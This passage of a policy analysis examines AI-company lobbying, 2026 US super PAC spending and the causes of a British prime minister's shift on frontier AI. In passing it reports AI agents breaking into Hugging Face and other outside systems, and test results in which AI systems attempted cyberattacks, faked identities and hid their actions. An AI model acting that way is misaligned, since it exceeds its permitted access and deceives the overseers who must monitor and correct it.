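lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry from October 2024 to December 2025, using the lists of ministers' meetings that departments publish each quarter. DSIT, then the science and technology department, held 314 of them, nearly five a week. In its AI meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry organisations combined. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister in the period, and none at DSIT.

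The two authors support ControlAI, whose campaign looks more impressive if the imbalance is large, so the figures need checking. They are slightly inconsistent. If all 314 meetings were with industry, a ratio of 8.7 to one implies about 36 meetings with everyone else, not 28. The authors may have treated roundtables with mixed guests differently in the two counts, but industry had far more meetings on either figure.

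The official lists show that such a count can obscure what ministers and companies discussed and how the companies' interests differ. DSIT (2025) lists separate meetings in early January 2025 between Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft and Google. Their stated subject was the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is about spreading AI, not regulating its developers. DSIT (2026) lists a meeting in October 2025 at which Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, discussed AI and copyright with Universal Music Group. Music companies and AI developers are on opposite sides of the copyright dispute.

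Independent counts use different definitions, so none confirms the 530, but they support its scale. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found that ministers met Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times between July and December 2024, and two technology lobby groups another 24 times. That is 19 meetings a month with seven organisations, on any subject. lgonza's total averages about 35 a month, on AI alone but with more than 50 organisations. *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* (Stacey and Milmo, 2025) found that Kyle met people from the sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven large companies in the first three months of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter.

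The true amount of contact is certainly higher, because the lists leave out informal conversations and most of what companies' own lobbying staff do. For ministers' political advisers, DSIT published only meetings with senior media figures. The Guardian spent twelve months on a freedom of information request before it could confirm that one adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had met American technology bosses 16 times, according to Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*.

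### What a meeting with a minister is worth

ControlAI has briefed mostly backbenchers and peers, while the companies have concentrated on ministers. Only ministers control the agenda, so a company that persuades one can keep a bill out of the King's Speech without a vote. A campaign that persuades a backbencher gets only a signature, a question or an amendment. Backbenchers influence the agenda indirectly, when enough of them worry a minister or party leader, as the Conservatives who wanted an EU referendum did. The companies lobby backbenchers too, as García Martínez heard from members, but MPs don't have to disclose their meetings.

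The clearest sign that access extended to the AI bill is a 25-minute meeting on 24 July 2024, a week after Labour's first King's Speech. According to documents that Democracy for Sale obtained, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". So the head of a company that the bill would have regulated got an early chance to comment on it. But Kyle publicly repeated his commitment to legislate two days later, so the meeting didn't immediately end plans for the bill.

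Even clearer requests are hard to connect to results. That September, Kyle told Amazon's cloud computing business that he would "advocate" for it with the competition regulator, which had two investigations involving the company. Later that month the regulator dropped one, which it might have done anyway, and continued the other.

Ministers who want data centres will meet the firms that build them, whatever those firms think of regulation, so the meetings may result from Labour's growth policy as much as they cause it. DSIT said it made "no apologies" for engaging with the sector and pointed to £44 billion of AI investment in a year. The published evidence doesn't show that companies asked ministers to drop the AI bill. They may not have needed to, because a bill can fail without any opposition if ministers never introduce it.

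### What companies spend in Washington

American companies must report how much they spend lobbying the federal government and which issues they lobby on, but not which side they take. The table covers four of these companies in 2026.

| Federal lobbying, $ million | January–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 13.1 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Nvidia | 3.89 | 2.15 | 6.04 |
| Anthropic | 3.53 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
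| OpenAI | 2.22 | 1.53 | 3.75 |

Meta's total is the sum of quarterly figures from Fortune (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The other figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). For the third quarter, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog POGO, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million together, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those differences make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the filings. POGO also reports that spending was 61% higher than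 in the same quarter of 2025, and this trend is probably more reliable than its total.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. This figure excludes in-house lobbying, and it overstates spending on outside AI lobbying because it counts a client's whole fee even if AI was only one of several issues on the form. Some clients were opponents of AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million, and another music body, which represents songwriters and publishers, paid more than Anthropic did.

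Anthropic has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI this year and supports some binding rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Companies also spend much of the money on other subjects. Meta lobbies on child safety, privacy and energy, and Anthropic had to deal with the Commerce Department in June after export controls took its models offline. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more careful, telling the Financial Times that the lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry.

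### Rival funds in the midterms

Election spending was more evenly divided. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Most of the figures below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
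|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Best-known backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Favoured candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Race involving Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

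Leading the Future won a much larger share of its races, mainly because it chose easier ones. Many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, used a similar strategy. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

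Leading the Future did badly in November's contested races. Its Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that two other Republicans the network had backed, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost. But 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans generally, so these defeats don't show that voters were punishing candidates for their AI backing.

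Leading the Future's most visible success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Public First had spent nearly twice as much to support him. A candidate can lose a primary for many reasons, so the result is weak evidence of whether the attacks worked. The attacks may still have made other legislators more cautious about sponsoring AI bills. They also hurt the network that paid for them. Brockman, who had already given $25 million, cancelled a second donation of the same size after many OpenAI employees objected, and another large donor left in October.

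Campaign spending doesn't guarantee that a candidate will support the donors' policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Public First may have chosen more reliable allies, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

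Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But a company that can't win over the public can still hire lobbyists to change a bill's wording, which few voters will read.

### Does the richer side usually win?

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tested whether money wins lobbying contests in Washington. To avoid studying only famous fights, they asked a random sample of lobbyists which issue each had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They interviewed people on the different sides of each issue and followed it for four years.

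Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in lobbying success. One reason was that rich and poor groups were often on the same side, so the two coalitions were more evenly matched than their best-known members. A much stronger pattern was for policy to stay the same, as it did on about 60% of the issues after four years. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

This doesn't prove that money has no effect. Baumgartner and his colleagues pointed out that existing policy already reflects the influence of whoever won earlier fights, so a wealthy group may just be defending what it has. The study also predates super PACs, which court rulings made possible in 2010. And it concerns the United States, while in Britain the status quo is easier to protect because ministers control the agenda.

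The study is slightly encouraging for legislators who want a frontier AI law, because having less money than OpenAI or Meta is a smaller handicap than it looks. But even well-funded campaigns for change fail more often than they succeed. Policy changed on 40% of the issues, and some of those changes must have gone against the people who first asked for change. A campaign that raised as much money as the companies would still have to get its bill past every veto player.

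The same bias works against the companies when they need a new law. Much of the industry wants Congress to override state AI laws, but its allies in Congress have repeatedly failed to pass pre-emption, once by 99 votes to one. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman warned supporters of regulation that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". A pre-emption bill would need 60 votes too. Some regulation is already law in California, New York and Illinois, so companies that dislike it now have to win a vote to remove it.

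### From opposing bills to asking for them

AI companies asked for regulation early, but their support often weakened when legislators wrote a bill. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and the next year it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws.

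Anthropic has been more willing to support particular bills. After legislators softened SB 1047, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he did not fully endorse it. He publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws in June 2025, and Anthropic endorsed the much milder SB 53 that September.

Some employees went further than their employers. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former staff of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter urging Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The signatories from OpenAI were asking him to approve a bill that the company opposed. Many of them presumably had shares that a strict law might make less valuable, which makes the letter more persuasive than a company statement. But the signatories were a small, self-selected part of the industry's workforce.

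In September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that the company wanted independent assessments of the largest developers and rules on when development should slow or stop. The same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the industry in an essay to slow down, though he rejected a complete pause. Anthropic's draft bill in October gave the government little power to block models, but Amodei's proposal of 30 November went further.

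### Concern or a moat?

The timing of AI companies' calls for regulation fits two explanations. The more charitable one is that the people who run these companies are afraid of what they are building and want a law that slows their rivals too, which would explain why the strongest calls came after the worst incidents. The other explanation is that the companies expected to be regulated and wanted to help write the rules. By September 2026 they had reason to expect it, because three states had passed laws, voters were angry and Congress was drafting bills.

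In regulatory capture, rules meant to control an industry end up serving it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. TechRadar applies the idea to AI, warning that large companies could turn expensive testing into a "moat" against smaller ones. If an annual audit cost $5 million, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 1% of that revenue on it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%.

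The argument that large AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors is weaker against laws that exempt small companies. OpenAI asked for rules that concentrate on the biggest developers, and the revenue thresholds in California and New York exempt start-ups from the more extensive duties. The companies most at risk are probably those just above the threshold and those that release their models openly, because a model can't be recalled once others have copied it.

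Many of the companies' actions are consistent with both concern for safety and self-interest. Infobae reports that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. Rivals may need this protection to agree on safety limits without breaking competition law, but they could also use it to put everyone else at a disadvantage.

Money is slightly better evidence of what a company believes. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's fundraising arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, although Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. Spending that much suggests that the company holds the position it is funding, but doesn't settle why, because a company might pay just as much for rules that hurt its competitors.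 OpenAI's case is more awkward, since its president helped fund the main campaign for light regulation in the same year that the company called for mandatory rules. He was spending his own money, but legislators could reasonably ask OpenAI which position its lobbyists take in private. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand the documents that would show this.

The best test of a company's motives is whether it supports provisions that would hurt it. A developer that mainly wants an advantage should favour duties it already meets and insist on pre-emption of state laws in return. One that is worried about the risks should accept inspectors it doesn't choose, a regulator that can block its next release, and state laws that go further than the federal one. Anthropic's October draft did poorly on this test and its November proposal did better. Anthropic's decision in Britain not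 to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release counts against it. A company can consistently ask for a rule that binds everyone and decline to follow it alone, but letting AISI test one model would have been a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, which Anthropic says it can't do by itself.

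## Did parliamentary pressure or events change the British government's position in 2026?

Between July and November 2026, Andy Burnham went from treating AI as a side issue to taking personal charge of it. ControlAI's signatories wanted a binding law on the most powerful systems, and he moved much less on that. Events and official advice explain the change better than parliamentary pressure does, though parliamentarians may have had some influence on his plans for the G20.

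### What Burnham announced

Burnham made his announcement on 30 November, at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He said that AI was at a "tipping point" and could become a technology that "creates significant harm", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He was most worried about recursive self-improvement without human involvement, which he said had "come a lot closer in recent months".

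*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript of the main exchange. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, the select committee that covers business and science, opened it with a question. Burnham replied with four principles, which his office called guardrails.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | What a law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | A power to stop a model |
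| Transparency | Developers say what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly | A duty to report, with penalties |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies | A right of access to models |
| AI for good | Society gets the benefits, and bad actors don't get the models | Rules on who may use the most dangerous ones |

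Burnham proposed none of the measures in the right-hand column. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent tests, which they could turn down. He wants the G20 to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

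He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and will chair it. Such a committee can settle arguments between departments, which would help an AI bill if the prime minister wanted one.

He didn't promise an AI bill when he set out the guardrails, and the release from 10 Downing Street contains no such promise. The only bill it mentions is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make the organisations it covers report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers planned an amendment committing them to review whether the bill should also cover government services. These rules protect the likely targets of an attack but don't require developers to show that their models are safe. The Budget had also provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

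Some of the November announcement repeated earlier positions. In September Burnham had told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that British officials had by then told AI companies they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened to legislate if they didn't get it. The November announcement added the four guardrails, the cabinet committee and a much more urgent tone. It was, if anything, less explicit about legislation than the threat in September or the AI minister's October promise to "legislate wherever necessary".

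No AI bill had followed by early December. The Week reported that on 2 December the minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack.

### The events before the speech

Burnham became prime minister in July, the same month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Agents from American companies also got into other outside systems that year. In a letter published on UK Parliament's website, a select committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from frontier developers "remain sufficient in light of this incident" and whether Britain had adequate requirements for reporting such incidents.

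The pressure increased in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies racing to build self-improving superintelligence of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at the company, then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. The warnings came in the same week as Alex Sobel's bill and the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

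Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about that report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but added that it "could be the source of solutions", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He invited members of all parties to join the government's discussions, but he didn't announce a new policy. Later that month he made his speech at the United Nations.

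In November, Byrne's committee published its report calling for a bill, about two weeks before the Liaison Committee hearing. Ben Lake had a Commons debate on advanced AI scheduled for 19 November. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the government on cyberattacks, warned that month that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The Bank of England raised concerns about frontier models in the last week of November, according to the Cyprus Mail.

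On Saturday 28 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits and pensions, said it had taken services offline because of a cyberattack. Burnham later said the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, and there was no evidence that personal data had been taken. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that same Saturday.

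### The institute's letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, dated their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day, 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to the committee. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were "highly uncertain".

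They were more definite about existing safety techniques. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, these had "significant limitations", and there was "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a Politico report, adds that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. If so, a government that waits for clear proof could act too late.

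The letter is expert judgement about the future, so it is weaker evidence than a test result. AISI also stands to gain money and influence when a prime minister takes AI risk seriously. But the directors stated their uncertainty plainly, and the institute has seen worrying behaviour first-hand. Eastern Eye reported that in recent tests, AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing without being told to.

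### Why a compact and not a bill?

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly take up some subjects and ignore others. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three things develop largely separately, and that a major change becomes likely when they come together.

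First, people in government have to see a condition as a problem they should do something about. A statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme can persuade them. Second, specialists must already have worked on a proposal. They discuss many ideas for years, and those that last tend to be practical, affordable and acceptable to the politicians who must adopt them. Third, the politics have to be favourable, for instance because a new leader has taken office or the public mood has changed.

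Kingdon called the short period when all three can be joined a "policy window". It closes when attention moves elsewhere or people feel they have dealt with the problem. Policy entrepreneurs, his term for people who have spent years promoting a proposal, try to attach it to the problem before the window closes.

AI-assisted attacks were a recognised problem in Britain by late November. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of them that month than in the previous six months combined. The politics were fairly favourable too, since he was a new prime minister with a G20 presidency ahead of him.

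Several proposals were also available, but most came from outside the government. Sobel had a full draft bill, which the government had rejected. An article on LabourList the previous December had suggested banning the pursuit of superintelligence and making AISI the regulator. Byrne's committee had the proposal closest to Labour's manifesto, but it was only two weeks old. Ministers had abandoned their own testing bill without consulting on it, but they had an institute that tests models and a plan to bring governments together, and Burnham used both.

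Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had made the same choice in 2023. The idea for the institute came out of a meeting that year in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced it that November at an international summit. A week later his science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs that ministers had put international agreement first because a law would take about a year and new models would arrive within six months. Labour's Matt Rodda complained that the King's Speech included a bill on London's pedicabs but not one on frontier AI, according to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*.

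Donelan's argument looks weak now, because a law begun then could have been in force well before Burnham spoke. The episode also shows that a British government can set up an institute and hold a summit in response to warnings from AI companies, without pressure from a ControlAI coalition. That makes it harder to credit the coalition with a similar response in 2026.

Kingdon's model explains the form of Burnham's response better than its timing. After almost any policy change, a researcher can find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and say that they came together. The model would be more useful if campaigners could have used it in October to predict that a policy window was about to open.

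### Looking for traces of each cause

Process tracing can help separate the possible causes. A researcher works out what evidence each cause should have left if it mattered, then looks for that evidence within the one case. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described two kinds of test. Failing a "hoop test" seriously weakens an explanation, but passing doesn't prove much. "Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence doesn't rule the explanation out.

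The value of a clue depends on how much more likely it is if the explanation is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds that AISI changed Burnham's mind start out even. If he was three times as likely to quote its letter if it had changed his mind as if it hadn't, his quoting it raises the odds to three to one, a 75% probability. But a prime minister who had already made up his mind would also want an expert letter to read out, and if he was just as likely to quote it then, the odds stay even.

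The simplest hoop test is whether an event came early enough to have caused a decision. The DWP attack and the letter came too late to have caused the G20 pledge, which Burnham made in September. The letter also seems too late to have caused most of the November announcement. Burnham said it had arrived the day before the hearing, and officials could hardly have devised a cabinet committee and an international compact overnight. He also told MPs he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. The letter probably put into writing what AISI had been telling him for some time.

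The attack had a clear effect on cyber security policy. The planned amendment on whether the cyber bill should cover government services and the urgent review of every department's defences are what one would expect after an attack on a government department. The attack's effect on Burnham's wider views is harder to measure, though it gave him a British example two days before he spoke.

Coxon's resignation had no visible effect on the answer Burnham gave Davey. But at the United Nations later that month, Burnham said governments must heed industry insiders who warned of an existential risk. He may have had Coxon and Hubinger in mind, but other insiders had given similar warnings since 2023.

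Burnham told Byrne that his intervention had come from conversations with the AI companies and other leaders, and from AISI. Some people in the industry had told him that intervention was needed. He did not include Parliament among these influences, although he was speaking to a committee of senior MPs and had good reason to flatter them. His account is only suggestive evidence, because politicians don't always know or admit what influenced them.

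The record of who had access to ministers also suggests that officials had more influence. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was an AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. In April 2026, after AISI reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, two ministers wrote to businesses across the country urging boards to prioritise cybersecurity, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI's findings could therefore prompt ministers to act, though in this case they only gave advice.

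MPs found it much harder to get AISI's attention. In July, Byrne's committee asked to meet the institute and waited almost two months for an answer. AISI then offered a date in the conference recess, when members would be away, according to a second letter on UK Parliament's website. The committee had access to ministers, having questioned Narayan on 8 July, but during that wait it couldn't arrange to speak to the best-informed officials.

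Narayan may have been the most important link. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding far above its level a few months earlier. This is close to conclusive evidence of influence from inside the government, but Burnham didn't say who had persuaded him, and an MP could have done so as easily as an official.

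### Whose words did he use?

Byrne told Burnham that the guardrails echoed many of the principles in his committee's report. Both include independent checks, but Burnham left out the compulsory assessments and new regulator the committee wanted. Amodei also proposed independent evaluators in an essay that November, along with testing, auditing and measures to manage the pace of development. Burnham's guardrails don't mention pace. So many people were asking for independent checks by then that the phrase isn't enough to identify whose idea he adopted.

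The wording of the Downing Street release suggests, though not conclusively, that ControlAI's campaign didn't directly shape the announcement. The release warns of "Recursive Self Improvement", the term in AISI's letter, and doesn't contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", which are central to the campaign. However, Downing Street may have avoided both words because ministers had just rejected a superintelligence ban.

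The best evidence for parliamentary influence is the G20 pledge. On 11 September the 70 or so MPs and peers asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to build a coalition against superintelligence, and later that month he told the United Nations that he would use it to seek rules on frontier AI. The request was specific and came before the pledge, but any government that wanted international rules would have thought of the G20, and Norway and Finland were already leading an initiative backed by more than 20 countries. Burnham didn't join that initiative, and said his plan would bring it together with others. He also adopted only the forum that the parliamentarians had suggested, proposing common standards instead of the ban they wanted.

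### The same events in Washington

The American government faced many of the same events. The companies whose agents broke into outside systems were American, and Coxon and Hubinger worked for one of them. Yet a few hours before Burnham's speech at the United Nations, President Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He said his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in".

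The incidents and the resignation therefore can't explain Burnham's position by themselves. Pressure from legislators can't either, because members of Congress had introduced several bills on frontier AI and pressed at least as hard.

The difference seems to come from what each leader wanted and whom he listened to. Trump has made beating China in AI a national priority, and rules that slowed American companies would conflict with it. Burnham has no British AI company as large as the American ones to protect, and he had a well-funded institute advising him and needed an agenda for the G20 presidency. The DWP attack was also a British event, so the two governments did not face the same shocks in November.

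Trump and Burnham differed less over law than over the danger of AI. Both had chosen voluntary commitments over a statute, and the American version was in some ways more specific. Trump persuaded six companies to sign his accord, and the White House later gave frontier developers a date by which to hire outside auditors. No company had signed Burnham's guardrails, and they set no comparable deadline.

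Relations with the United States also limit what the British government is willing to do. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister who wanted Britain to join the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, said the government wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because of AISI's special access to American models. If he is right, that access may have given Burnham a reason to be cautious about regulating AI, even though AISI had warned him about the technology.

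### Did legislators prepare the ground?

Supporters of the parliamentary campaign can argue that it works gradually, so its influence can't be judged from one speech. Kingdon found that proposals usually need a long period of "softening up", in which advocates repeat an idea until it no longer sounds strange. More than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed binding regulation by December 2025, when Lord Goldsmith complained to City AM that governments were miles behind the companies. By the time Burnham spoke about losing control of AI, members of both Houses had been discussing it for at least a year. He could expect a serious hearing from the Liaison Committee, and Byrne had a detailed question ready.

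This is plausible, and it fits García Martínez's account of how little most members knew when she began. But it is very hard to test, because almost any later event is consistent with it. Campaigners would have a stronger case if an official or minister said that parliamentary concern had made the announcement easier, or if Burnham had taken up a demand that came only from Parliament.

Journalists mostly credited events and officials. According to The Week, Tom Ough wrote in UnHerd that it had taken the DWP attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The Financial Times described a steep learning curve. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street needed to show it had the issue under control, which suggests that fear of looking unprepared also mattered. Ough's account convincingly explains the urgency of 30 November but leaves out the September speech.

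Official advice and a run of alarming events probably caused most of the change. Parliament probably had a smaller effect, which may have included the timing of the G20 pledge, but public evidence isn't enough to estimate its share. It would help to know when officials first drafted the G20 plan, who argued for Narayan's promotion, and what AISI told Burnham before its letter. The government's quarterly lists of ministers' meetings may eventually show whom Burnham met that autumn, but cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years.
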